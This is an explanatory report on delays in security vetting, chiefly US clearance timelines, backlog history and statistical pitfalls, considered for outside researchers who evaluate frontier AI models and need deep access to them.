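# Delays and losses from security vetting of scarce technical researchers

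## What security vetting is and why it matters for AI safety researchers

Security vetting is the checking of a person's identity, history and ties before an organisation trusts that person with sensitive information or systems. Governments vet the officials, soldiers and contractors who handle their secrets. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar task, because they and the governments that oversee them want researchers from outside the company to examine powerful models for dangerous abilities, preferably before release. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Whoever grants such access wants to know who will receive it. But few people can do this work, and an organisation may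 lose one of them if its vetting is slow.

Most of the evidence about slow vetting concerns government clearances, which are only partly comparable to vetting by AI companies. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. Laws and executive orders determine who needs one, who may grant it and on what grounds. A company decides for itself who may access its models, and grants that access under a contract. When outside laboratories tested GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated the assessments itself and supplied early checkpoints (saved versions of the model from before its release), according to *Strengthening safety with external testing*. A company can also change its checks from one month to the next. Because of these differences, US clearance statistics can't be used to estimate a company's likely delay. In both cases, though, an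 applicant with other offers is waiting for permission that may not come.

### One applicant's path to a Top Secret clearance

The United States classifies information by how much harm a leak could do. Disclosing Confidential material could damage national security, disclosing Secret material could seriously damage it, and disclosing Top Secret material is expected to cause "exceptionally grave" damage. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a designation that gives holders of a Top Secret clearance access to particular closed compartments, not a further level.

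A machine-learning researcher who is up for a US agency post that requires a Top Secret clearance cannot apply for the clearance herself. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (2026), a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, says she first needs a conditional job offer and a sponsor. She must also be a US citizen. That rule alone excludes many candidates in this field, as many of the country's leading AI experts are immigrants, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) from LawAI, a legal research institute. Non-citizens can sometimes get limited access by other means, but not a clearance.

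The applicant next fills out Standard Form 86, a questionnaire about where she has lived, worked and studied. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations, sets out the rules in *Investigations & Clearance Process*. She gives fingerprints and signs releases so that investigators can obtain her records. Her sponsor may send the form back if something is missing. If she gives a false answer, she can lose the job, be barred from federal service or be prosecuted. She must also list foreign nationals with whom she has close or continuing contact, and a scientist with long-standing co-authors abroad may have many to list.

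The sponsoring agency then runs quick checks on her identity, citizenship and credit, and searches federal financial and law-enforcement databases. If these turn up nothing, the agency may grant her provisional access, which lets her start before the final decision, often with limits. US agencies call this an interim clearance when it covers classified information and a preliminary determination when it lets a person take up a job. The agency can withdraw it at any time, and a refusal to grant it does not count against her later. Experts whom LawAI consulted said that an interim clearance can save several months, but that some agencies attach so many restrictions that the new hire can do little useful work.

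During the investigation stage, officials or contractors search records and interview people. They may contact courts, police forces, employers, universities and creditors, and talk to the applicant's friends, family, colleagues, neighbours and landlords. If the applicant has lived in several places, several investigators may work on the case at the same time. One of them will probably also interview the applicant to clear up gaps and discrepancies. The investigators write up their findings and send the file to the sponsoring agency, but they don't decide the case themselves.

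Adjudication is the stage at which an official weighs those findings and grants or refuses the clearance. US adjudicators apply thirteen published guidelines, listed in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). They include foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Very little disqualifies an applicant automatically, because adjudicators must consider a person's whole history, including how long ago something happened and what has changed since. Some intelligence and law-enforcement agencies also require a polygraph, or a medical or psychological examination. Agencies differ in the risks they will accept, so the same researcher might pass at one and fail at another.

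A favourable decision makes her eligible for access to classified material but does not by itself grant it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). She must also need the particular information for her work, sign a non-disclosure agreement and attend any required briefing. Reported times vary with the stages they include. The US government's Performance Accountability Council, in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), gave an average of 57 days for the investigation alone in the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases, whereas LawAI put the whole of a Top Secret case with SCI at six months to a year or more.

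Once cleared, she enters continuous vetting, in which automated record checks replace a full recheck every five to ten years. The checks flag signs of trouble in areas such as criminal activity, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity, and an alert leads to further inquiry. She must also report certain life changes and update her questionnaire every five years.

If she later moves to another agency, she should not have to start again. Under reciprocity, which some recent US reports call transfer of trust, one body accepts another's vetting decision without repeating the vetting. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, treats reciprocity as an alternative to a new adjudication. Officials look up the earlier decision in a shared system and judge whether they can accept it. But according to LawAI, people can wait weeks or months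 for a new agency to honour an active clearance, partly because agencies interpret the standards differently.

### The bodies that do the vetting

Until 2019 the main US investigator was the National Background Investigations Bureau, part of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency. The bureau's open cases peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, according to *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026), from the trade outlet ClearanceJobs. The White House's *Executive Order 13869* (2019) moved the work to the Defense Department, where the bureau became part of DCSA. OPM (2019) announced the completed transfer on October 1 of that year.

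DCSA now conducts 95 percent of federal background investigations, for more than 100 agencies, according to its *Personnel Vetting*. It also adjudicates for the Defense Department, which accounts for most of the people eligible for classified information or sensitive posts. GAO put the total at about 5.4 million in October 2022, of whom about 5 million were defence personnel or contractors. The Director of National Intelligence sets the common rules for investigators and adjudicators across the government.

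Britain has a more centralised service. The government created UK Security Vetting (UKSV) in January 2017 by merging the vetting services of the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Since April 2020 it has been part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), UKSV had received an average of 164,700 requests a year since 2018-19 for the two common lower clearances, and 17,900 for Developed Vetting, the most searching of the main levels. The table follows the government's guidance *National security vetting* (2024). It omits the Accreditation Check, which is for aviation workers, and the enhanced versions of the two highest levels, which only a few posts require.

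| Level | What it is mainly for | What the checks include |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (not a clearance) | Any access to government assets | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions |
| Counter Terrorist Check, or Level 1B | Work near public figures at risk, at certain sensitive sites, or with material useful to terrorists | The baseline, plus a security questionnaire, the employer's own records, spent convictions and Security Service records |
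| Security Check | Regular, uncontrolled access to SECRET material | The above, plus credit and financial history |
| Developed Vetting | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material | The above, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees |

A spent conviction is one old enough that a person no longer has to disclose it for most purposes. The Security Service, or MI5, is Britain's domestic intelligence agency.

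### What a company can check for itself

In Britain, employers rather than UKSV carry out the checks in the baseline row of the table, so that row is a fair guide to what a private company can do. A company admitting an outside researcher can verify a passport, confirm past jobs and degrees, and obtain a criminal record check where the law allows. It can also call referees and compare the researcher's name and institution with published sanctions lists. For a scientist, it can read the published work and ask who funds it. Much of this takes days if former employers reply promptly.

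Companies cannot carry out most of the other checks in the table. No company can search MI5's files, and an ordinary employer does not see spent convictions. In the United States, a company lacks the government's access to law-enforcement databases and to data on terrorism and foreign travel. It might hire private investigators to talk to neighbours, but applicants who lie on its questionnaire do not face prosecution for lying to a federal agency. A company also cannot request a US clearance merely to protect an unreleased model, because a clearance requires a government sponsor and a post that involves classified information.

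Company screening should therefore be reasonably good at exposing a false identity, an invented career or a sanctioned employer. It is poorly suited to finding a researcher with a clean record whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited. But unlike a government agency, a company can admit a foreign citizen, accept another organisation's checks on the basis of a phone call, or let someone start on the first day with a restricted account.

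### Why deeper access raises the question

Many people already use these models with no vetting beyond a credit card, so the need for vetting depends on how much access an outsider gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model access. With black-box access, a researcher can send the model questions and read its outputs, but cannot look inside. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the system, including the ability to fine-tune it (change its behaviour through further training).

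Each deeper level of access to a model helps researchers find faults they would miss by only asking it questions, but it also gives a dishonest or careless researcher more information to steal or leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, which companies treat as trade secrets. Someone who can fine-tune a model and probe its safety filters learns how to get round those filters. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

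Black-box access can also be dangerous, because a researcher who can't see a model's internals may still have a version that will answer anything. SecureBio (2026), an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the usual filter on biological content switched off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of expert knowledge in biology and biosecurity. An employer would want to know something about anyone who was going to spend a week with such a system, even if that person couldn't read its activations. Deep access is therefore best understood as anything beyond the public product: unreleased models, models without safeguards, internal activations, fine-tuning, or the weights themselves (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run).

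Vetting is only one possible protection. Charnock and colleagues also list non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and interfaces that let researchers run certain internal analyses without holding the weights. They mention personnel screening chiefly for evaluators who need to be physically present. They draw many of these measures from other industries where outside inspection is routine, and think the measures can probably contain the risks.

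### Why scarcity changes the cost of a delay

Slow vetting does more harm when candidates who give up are hard to replace, as is usually the case in AI safety. LawAI divided the expertise relevant to AI emergencies into eight categories, from model evaluation to hardware, and found most of it outside the US government, in companies, universities, nonprofits and among independent researchers. The government's teams were small and overstretched, and the leading companies paid far more than it could. These findings rest largely on interviews and concern the sudden hiring of experts in a crisis, so they are better evidence of where experts work than of how many are driven away by slow vetting.

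The fewer suitable candidates there are, the more likely a long security check is to lose all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each candidate has a 30 percent chance of giving up during the check, and that they decide independently. The chance of losing all of them is about six in a million with ten candidates (0.3 to the tenth power), 9 percent with two, and 30 percent with one. Real candidates' decisions are not fully independent, since a single long queue may put off all of them, which makes losing all of them more likely.

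Vetting delays can also prevent work from being done even when the candidate stays. A specialist waiting for clearance cannot contribute to the test the company wanted her for, and if she is the only person who knows how to run a particular kind of evaluation, nobody runs it. In an ordinary government post, she can start late and make up some of the time. But SecureBio had its copies of GPT-5.5 for eight days, so a tester who passed the checks after that would have been too late to test the model.

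## Measuring how long vetting takes

For US posts that require the most thorough vetting, official waiting times for the same three months of 2026 range from 24 to 243 days because the figures cover different stages, different people and different shares of the cases. Setting a start date requires a different figure from judging whether investigators are working faster.

### One quarter, five waiting times

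Most of the figures for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June 2026) come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Trusted Workforce 2.0 is the vetting reform the council launched in 2018. ClearanceJobs published separate figures for contractors, which DCSA had presented to the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials and contractors discuss security rules.

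The council groups cases by the risk attached to the post. High-risk posts include those that need a Top Secret clearance, and moderate-risk posts include those that need a Secret clearance. Both groups also include positions of public trust that involve no classified information. The table gives averages in days.

| Waiting time, April to June 2026 | Whose cases | High risk or Top Secret | Moderate risk or Secret |
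|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination | Agencies that reported | 24 | 11 |
| Investigation only, fastest 90% | DCSA investigations | 67 | 49 |
| Investigation only, all cases | DCSA investigations | 82 | 57 |
| End to end, fastest 90% (projected) | Whole government | 146 | 82 |
| End to end, all cases | Contractors seeking a first clearance | 243 | 197 |

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows the average time for high-risk investigations falling from 157 to 60 days, but the main report for the same quarter shows it falling from 157 to 67. The council had also given the 60-day figure a quarter earlier, for a period in which the main report now puts the average at 90 days, and another of its 2026 reports gave 57. The supplement's target for high-risk cases is also 60 days, so somebody may have copied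 the wrong number, but the council does not explain the difference. The 67-day figure is safer to use because the main report lists it with figures for earlier quarters and the average for all cases.

### Which stages the figure covers

Faster investigations may not shorten the whole wait for a clearance by much. Contractors waited 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, of which initiation took 20, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. For a Secret clearance, the same stages took 21, 59 and 117 days. The investigation made up 40 percent of the Top Secret wait and 30 percent of the Secret wait.

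Faster investigations had also added to the delay at the next stage, adjudication. A DCSA adviser told the committee in March 2026 that completing old investigations had sent a surge of cases to adjudicators, according to the minutes (NISPPAC, 2026). She said the adjudicators then had a backlog of 3,000 cases at the Top Secret level and 9,000 at the Secret level.

Official figures have also tended to leave out the time applicants spend on their own paperwork. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which collects the data, used to start counting on the day the applicant submitted her form. GAO found that this omitted up to 15 days, with 3 to 10 spent filling in the form and another 2 to 5 correcting it if the agency found a mistake. ODNI planned a new measure for fiscal 2026 that would include this time. But according to the minutes of the March meeting, initiation begins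 only after the applicant has sent the form, so the 243 days may still leave out a week or more.

End-to-end figures stop when an agency records its decision, so they leave out any further wait before a cleared person can start work. Contractors who need SCI access, for example, must first go through a step called indoctrination. The Defense Department's representative told the March meeting that an Air Force pilot scheme had cut the processing time for this step by 60 to 80 percent, which recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. The wait must have been substantial to cause losses of that size.

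### Whose cases are in the average

The best comparison between groups comes from October to December 2025, when the government-wide and contractor figures both covered the fastest 90 percent of cases from end to end. The Performance Accountability Council reported 205 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 92 days for a first Secret clearance across the government. For contractors alone, ClearanceJobs (2026) reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, which is 22 and 64 days longer.

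In an article for ClearanceJobs, William Henderson, a retired federal clearance investigator, attributed the gap to the very large number of military recruits included in the government-wide averages. An 18-year-old recruit has few past addresses, jobs or foreign contacts to check. Most recruits probably need only a Secret clearance, which would fit the wider gap at that level.

Henderson expects the Defense Department's civil servants to wait about as long as contractors, though the council's averages combine civil servants and soldiers. The contractor figures are therefore the better guide for a 35-year-old machine-learning researcher who has worked in three countries, but that researcher's wait is likely to be longer.

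### What the slowest tenth adds

The practice of reporting only the fastest 90 percent of cases comes from a rule Congress made in 2004. Leaving out the slowest cases gives a fair picture of the ordinary applicant's wait, but is useless for anyone with an unusual case. In April to June 2026, the council started reporting on all cases. It acknowledged that this would make its figures look slower, but said they would be closer to reality.

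The council gave both averages for that quarter, so we can estimate how long the excluded cases took. The fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, so the slowest tenth averaged (82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1, or about 217 days. Rounding in the published averages could change this by about ten days. The same calculation gives about 270 days for high-risk cases in the previous quarter, and about 129 days for moderate-risk cases in April to June. These times cover only the investigation, not the adjudication that follows.

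Henderson lists foreign involvement, along with financial problems, criminal conduct and substance abuse, among the things that can make a case take much longer than average, but he gives no data. A delay from foreign ties is plausible because an investigator can pull a US credit file almost immediately but may need weeks to confirm that someone spent five years at a university abroad.

AI researchers are probably more likely than other applicants to have slow cases, since so many come from other countries. If 40 percent of a group of researchers had slow cases, instead of 10 percent, and the averages for fast and slow cases stayed the same, their investigations would average 127 days (0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 217), compared with the official 82. The 40 percent is an assumption for illustration, not an estimate.

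It would be a mistake to think that the slow cases are mostly people whom the government ought to refuse. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews proposed refusals for contractors, told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Even if every refusal fell in the slowest tenth, four-fifths of the people in that tenth would pass in the end. (The 98 percent includes rechecks of people who already had a clearance, so the rate for first-time applicants could be somewhat lower.)

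The switch to reporting all cases also makes it hard to tell whether waits are growing. The reported Top Secret wait for contractors was 227 days at the end of 2025 and 243 by mid-2026, but the first figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and the second includes them, so the underlying wait may well have fallen. ClearanceJobs warned readers against such comparisons.

### Missed goals and faulty statistics

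GAO told Congress in February 2026 that agencies had missed their timeliness goals for nearly every phase of the vetting process. In January to March 2025, the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days from start to finish, against a goal of 114, and that average had been rising since fiscal 2022. Agencies had not met the goal for the investigation stage since 2021, at either the Secret or the Top Secret level. By January to March 2026, the same end-to-end average had fallen to 148 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council, but the target is now 75.

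The official statistics were unreliable. For its 2025 audit, GAO checked 305 figures from seven agencies for April to June 2024 against the agencies' own case records. It found that 39 percent were inaccurate and another 24 percent were incomplete. Of the 42 figures on timeliness, 36 were inaccurate, by 1 to 63 percent. GAO did not pick the seven agencies at random, but they are responsible for reporting on more than 90 percent of people with a clearance. GAO could not tell whether the case records were right, so it may have missed errors.

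Thirty of those 36 inaccurate figures resulted from DCSA excluding the slowest 10 percent of cases separately for each stage, which made the stages look faster than they were. ODNI had told agencies to exclude the 10 percent of cases with the longest end-to-end times, then average each stage over the remaining cases.

Suppose there are ten applicants. Eight of them spend 20 days in initiation, 60 in investigation and 20 in adjudication. Ann's investigation takes 160 days and Ben's adjudication takes 220, while their other stages take the usual time. Ben has the longest wait overall, so ODNI's method drops him, and the investigation stage averages 71 days over the other nine. DCSA's method drops Ben from the adjudication average but Ann from the investigation average, so the investigation average is 60 days and doesn't reflect Ann's delay.

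The real errors were of a similar size. DCSA's method gave the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, an average initiation time of 28 days, when the correct figure was 36. ODNI also credited the Defense Department with meeting a goal for contractors that it had missed. DCSA used the faulty method from fiscal 2020 and corrected it from the first quarter of fiscal 2025, so stage averages from before the correction aren't comparable with later ones.

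GAO later reported that ODNI had still not addressed the reliability of its data. The newest figures also raise doubts, since the council's main report lists 121,000 open DCSA cases for April to June 2026 and its supplement lists more than 152,000.

Even accurate figures are published late. The council's end-to-end data run a quarter behind its other numbers. Contractor figures come out at NISPPAC's public meetings. These took place in May 2025 and March 2026, and the next is set for September 2, 2026, according to *Registration Now Open for NISPPAC Public Meeting on September 2, 2026* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which runs the committee. An average also describes people who applied long before it was published, so it may not match the wait for someone who applies today. For example, a contractor whose case closed in mid-May 2026 after 243 days had applied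 in mid-September 2025.

### The estimate that 80 percent can start early

The council estimates that about 80 percent of people who go through US vetting can start work on a preliminary determination, before vetting is complete. For high-risk posts, that determination took an average of 24 days in April to June 2026. If the council's estimate is right, most new staff would wait much closer to 24 days than to 146 before starting work.

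The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that the data behind this estimate are weak. There is no central system, so agencies compile the numbers by hand, and they measure in different ways. Only about half of them responded in the latest round, and the council has limited ability to audit their responses. If the agencies that responded employ half of the workers, and 80 percent of those workers can start early, the share for the whole government could be anywhere between 40 and 90 percent, depending on the share at the agencies that did not respond.

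The reported times are also surprisingly short. They already beat the targets of 45 days for most high-risk cases and 25 days for moderate-risk ones, which agencies do not have to meet until the end of fiscal 2028. Perhaps the agencies that can report their times are the better-organised ones.

A bigger problem with applying the estimate to AI specialists is that it covers every kind of worker. Preliminary determinations jumped in April to June 2026, largely because the Agriculture Department's cases in the lowest vetting tier tripled. Someone in a low-risk job at that department can do useful work while her investigation continues, but a specialist hired to study a classified system can do very little unless she also gets an interim clearance, which may come with limits. The foreign ties that slow a full investigation may also raise concerns in the early checks.

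The share of contractors who receive an interim clearance, and how long they wait for it, would be far more useful to such a specialist than the 80 percent figure. Henderson says DCSA could publish both.

### Vetting the person and approving the project

Some long waits are for a secure facility rather than for a decision about the researcher. Contractors complained to NISPPAC in March 2026 that accrediting a secure facility takes 12 to 18 months. An employer may well describe that wait as a vetting delay, even when the researcher is already cleared and only lacks a room to work in.

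Schemes that give academics access to sensitive data tend to vet both the researcher and the project. A researcher who wants to use confidential US census records needs approval for both. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain data from very large online platforms. The regulator considers the applicant's institution, funding and independence from commercial interests, and whether the project needs the data. A single waiting time for either scheme covers both decisions, so it can't fairly be compared with the time for a security clearance or a commercial employment check, which concern only the person.

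At AI companies, too, vetting time can be confused with other delays. Before an outside researcher gets access to an unreleased model, the company may have to agree on a research plan, negotiate a contract and set up accounts. If vetting and contract negotiations start on the same day, and vetting ends on day 10 but the negotiations end on day 40, a faster background check would not have let the researcher start any sooner.

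### A procedure for measuring the wait

A company that measures its own vetting can make all the same mistakes. To avoid this, it should record five dates for every outside researcher:

1. the day it first asks her for information;
2. the day she submits a complete form;
3. the day any provisional access begins;
4. the day someone records the final decision;
5. the day she can use the model at the depth her work requires.

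The end-to-end time runs from the first date to the fourth. The researcher will care more about the time from the first date to the fifth, or to the third if provisional access is enough for her work. The company should log separate start and end dates for the project approval and the contract, even when they overlap with the vetting.

For each of these times, it should report the median (half of the researchers wait no longer than this) and the 90th percentile (nine in ten wait no longer than this). If ten researchers apply, and nine get a decision after 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 20 and 60 days while the tenth is still waiting on day 90, the median is 9.5 days and the 90th percentile is 60. The old US convention would average the fastest nine and give 15 days, which hides both the typical wait and the long one.

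The example also shows why the company should group researchers by when they started rather than when they finished. A report on completed cases would leave out the person still waiting on day 90, and would show shorter waits while the hardest cases were stuck. Anyone who withdraws should stay in the records, with the date of withdrawal. If the company deletes those records, its waiting times will appear to improve whenever someone withdraws because of a long wait.

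First-time applicants need separate figures. Within the Defense Department, accepting someone who already has a clearance takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Averaging one such person with a contractor who waited 243 days gives about 122 days, which is far from either wait. Non-citizens also need separate figures, and the US statistics don't cover them because non-citizens cannot hold a clearance. A company that vets a dozen non-citizens a year should list each wait instead of calculating percentiles, because with so few people the 90th percentile depends on the slowest one or two.

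## How vetting backlogs build up and clear

An applicant for a security clearance spends most of the wait in a queue. In January 2018, US investigators had about 5.4 million hours of fieldwork left on some 710,000 open cases, or less than eight hours per case, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Background Investigations Bureau's Backlog of Background Investigation Cases* (2021). Top Secret cases need more work than most, but far less than the year or so that their investigations were taking.

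### The arithmetic of a queue

The average time in a queue equals the number of open cases divided by the number finished per month. If an office that can finish 20 checks a month and has nobody waiting starts to receive 30 requests a month, its queue grows by ten people every month. After six months, 60 people are waiting and a newcomer will wait three months (60 divided by 20), even though the staff are working as fast as before.

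Even if demand falls back to 20 requests a month, the office can only keep pace, so the queue remains and each new applicant still waits three months. If the office hires enough people to finish 25 checks a month, it will need a year to clear the 60 cases, twice as long as they took to build up.

The National Background Investigations Bureau's *Report on Backlog of Personnel Security Clearance Investigations* (2018) provides figures for testing the rule. On July 2, 2018, the bureau had 215,593 first-time Secret investigations open, and it had finished 109,856 in the previous three months. The rule gives a wait of 179 days, the same as the average the bureau reported. For Top Secret, the rule gives 313 days, but the reported average was 390.

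One likely reason for the gap is that the rule is exact only when a queue is steady. A reported average describes people whose cases have just closed, many of whom joined when the queue was a different length. Three months later, when both queues were shorter, the rule gave 153 days for Secret and 294 for Top Secret, but the averages in the National Background Investigations Bureau's next quarterly update were 183 and 378. A new applicant can therefore expect a shorter wait than the official average if the queue is shrinking, and a longer one if it is growing.

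Counting cases can also make a queue look shorter than it is, because simple cases leave quickly and hard ones pile up. In one week of January 2018, the bureau finished 40,010 cases and had 709,617 open, about 18 weeks of work at that rate. Measured in hours of fieldwork, the open cases amounted to 39 weeks of work.

### How the US queue grew

The table shows the number of open investigations at the bureau and its predecessor, and at DCSA from October 2019. The February 2019 figure comes from GAO's web page *Government-wide Personnel Security Clearance Process*. Several others come from the trade outlets Breaking Defense and MeriTalk.

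| Date | Open cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 190,700 | GAO |
| April 2017 | 581,200 | GAO |
| February 2018 | 710,800 | GAO |
| April 2018 (peak) | 725,000 | Breaking Defense |
| February 2019 | 565,000 | GAO |
| August 2019 | Under 360,000 | Breaking Defense |
| October 2019 | 302,000 | MeriTalk |
| January 2020 | Just over 200,000 | MeriTalk |
| January 2025 | About 266,000 | Calculated from Performance Accountability Council |
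| December 2025 | 117,000 | Performance Accountability Council |
| January 2026 | 98,000 | Performance Accountability Council |
| April to June 2026 | Over 152,000 | Performance Accountability Council |

Since early 2022 the count has left out rechecks and some other types of case. These have averaged a tenth of the total since then, so the January 2026 figure would be about 109,000 if they were included.

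The queue began to grow when OPM lost most of its investigators. In September 2014 it cancelled the contract of USIS, its largest investigation contractor, which the government had accused of skipping required reviews. *Security Clearance Reform* (Phalen, 2018), a statement to the Senate by the bureau's director, reports a loss of about 4,500 investigators, or 64 percent of the workforce, which implies a fall from about 7,000 to 2,500. The workforce had recovered only to 5,843 by October 2016. It passed 7,200 in early 2018, at about the time the queue stopped growing.

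New standards added to the backlog by requiring more work on each case. The government had agreed on them in 2012 but began to phase them in only in October 2014, a month after the cancellation. The National Background Investigations Bureau told Congress that the standards had their greatest effects in October 2015, when they took effect for Secret-level cases, and in October 2016, when they took effect for Top Secret ones. Phalen also mentioned growing demand from other agencies.

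The theft of data from OPM's computers, which came to light in 2015, probably mattered less. Intelligence officials told GAO that it was one cause of delay, along with a government shutdown and a security review that led OPM to suspend the website where applicants submitted their forms. But suspending the website mostly changes when cases arrive, not how many there are, and the bureau did not mention the breach when it explained the backlog to Congress.

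The contractor's departure doesn't fully explain the delays either. GAO found that agencies that ran their own investigations also struggled to meet their deadlines. In fiscal 2012, two years before the cancellation, 73 percent of the agencies for which GAO had data missed the goals for first-time Secret clearances in at least three of the four quarters. By fiscal 2016 the share was 98 percent.

Waits grew roughly in line with the number of open cases. In fiscal 2014, when about 160,000 cases were open, a Secret investigation took 28 days and a Top Secret one took 77, according to ClearanceJobs (2018). By early 2018, there were 4.4 times as many open cases. Secret investigations took 132 days, or 4.7 times as long, and Top Secret ones took more than 323 days, or 4.2 times as long.

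### How much of the queue was backlog

An office that meets all its deadlines still has open cases, because each one takes some weeks to complete. Phalen told the Senate that the bureau could meet its goals with 160,000 to 180,000 open cases. Aftergood (2018) pointed out in *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* that about 530,000 of the 710,000 cases open in March 2018 were therefore backlog. But news reports often treated every open case as late. Breaking Defense, for example, described the 725,000 cases at the peak as "delayed clearances".

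Phalen said that about 164,000 of the open cases were simple record checks or investigations for building passes and ordinary government jobs, and 206,000 were rechecks of people who already had a clearance. That left about 340,000 investigations for a first clearance, less than half of the total.

Officials have also changed what they consider a normal load. The Inspector General's audit gave the bureau's normal range as 180,000 to 220,000 cases. In January 2020, senators announced that the queue had reached what FEDagent's *Security Clearance Backlog Hits Steady State* called a "steady state", though it was still slightly above the load Phalen had called normal two years earlier. The Performance Accountability Council now has a target of 100,000 cases.

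The totals are not fully reliable. The OPM Office of the Inspector General asked for the lists of cases behind the bureau's weekly totals, and the bureau could not reproduce them. DCSA, which had taken over the bureau by the time the audit came out, rejected the finding and said the documentation was adequate. An error large enough to hide a rise of half a million cases seems unlikely, but small week-to-week changes may mean little.

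### What cut the US backlog

The bureau hired more investigators, which let it finish more cases each month. By October 2018, it and its contractors had 8,762 investigators, 50% more than two years earlier. New investigators work slowly at first, so the effect of hiring takes time to show.

The government also reduced the work in each case. By December 2017 officials had approved 17 measures, according to Aftergood, including telephone interviews with referees and more video interviews, which save investigators travel time. In May 2018 the government relaxed parts of the 2012 standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Backlog of Security Clearance Investigations Declines* reported that the inventory then fell from 725,000 to 657,000 in about three months. Officials attributed the drop to the process changes and the extra investigators.

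The outstanding work may have started to fall before the number of cases did. Between late January and mid-July 2018, open cases fell by only 1 percent, but outstanding fieldwork fell by 13 percent, from 5.38 million hours to 4.70 million. Shorter investigations would explain this, but investigators may instead have finished more of the difficult cases.

Much of the early drop in the backlog came from rechecks. From July to October 2018, open rechecks fell by about 39,000, while open first-time clearance investigations fell by 25,000. The long-term plan was to replace most rechecks with continuous vetting, which would keep them out of the queue. Defense Department officials told GAO that, given their workload and funding, they saw no alternative to this change for some clearance holders. State Department officials worried that automated checks would miss local police records that were not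 yet in electronic form.

Provisional access, which officials also encouraged, lets people work while they wait but does not shorten the queue. Nobody could say how much it helped in 2018, because each agency granted its own interim clearances and the bureau had no count of them.

The bureau also sent teams of investigators to places with many applicants. One of its largest efforts was at Los Alamos and Sandia, two nuclear weapons laboratories that compete for scientists and engineers. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questions for the Record* (2018), the bureau picked about 1,040 urgent cases there for a two-month effort. By early May 2018 it had completed 77 percent of the individual checks at Los Alamos and 91 percent at Sandia. But the laboratories still had 7,316 open cases for Q clearances, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret. All such efforts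 since April 2016 had covered just under 22,000 cases, equal to about 3 percent of the inventory.

An agency could also pay 8 percent extra for priority, which typically made an investigation 50 to 60 percent faster. This helps an employer with one indispensable specialist, but it only reorders the queue, so other applicants wait longer.

Reported waits stayed high well after the queue began to shrink. In May 2019, when the inventory was more than a quarter below its peak, Breaking Defense reported average waits of 221 days for a Secret clearance and 534 for Top Secret. These were longer than the bureau's averages for 2018, though they may cover more stages. Clearing old cases would raise the average, since a case open for two years counts toward it only when it closes.

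Faster investigations can also move the queue to the adjudicators. Suppose the office in the example hires enough investigators to finish 30 cases a month, but its adjudicator can decide only 20. Her backlog then grows by ten cases a month, and applicants wait as long as before. DCSA's adjudicators seem to have had this problem in early 2026. From July to September 2025, adjudication across the government already took an average of 40 days for high-risk posts and 37 for moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The goals were 15 and 10 days.

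### Growth, a sharp fall and growth again

The improvement of 2020 did not last. Investigation times rose throughout fiscal 2024, according to the Performance Accountability Council. In July 2024 Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, still put the queue at a steady 200,000 or so, in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0* (2026), the published record of a hearing. Six months later it was about 266,000. (The council gives this figure indirectly, by describing the 117,000 cases at the end of 2025 as a 56 percent decline since January.)

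At the hearing, Warner complained mainly about the government's new computer system for vetting, which it had expected to finish in 2019 for $700 million. By mid-2024 it had spent $850 million and the system was still not fully working. DCSA therefore had to keep its old systems running, which is unlikely to have helped, but Warner did not blame the old systems for longer queues.

The council credits the 2025 drop in the inventory to efficiency reforms at DCSA, but doesn't say how much each one contributed. It also points out that agencies had almost stopped requesting unnecessary rechecks. These requests fell from 7,716 in January to March 2025 to 337 in October to December. That may have freed some investigators, but it can explain only a small part of a drop of about 150,000 cases, especially since the inventory no longer includes rechecks.

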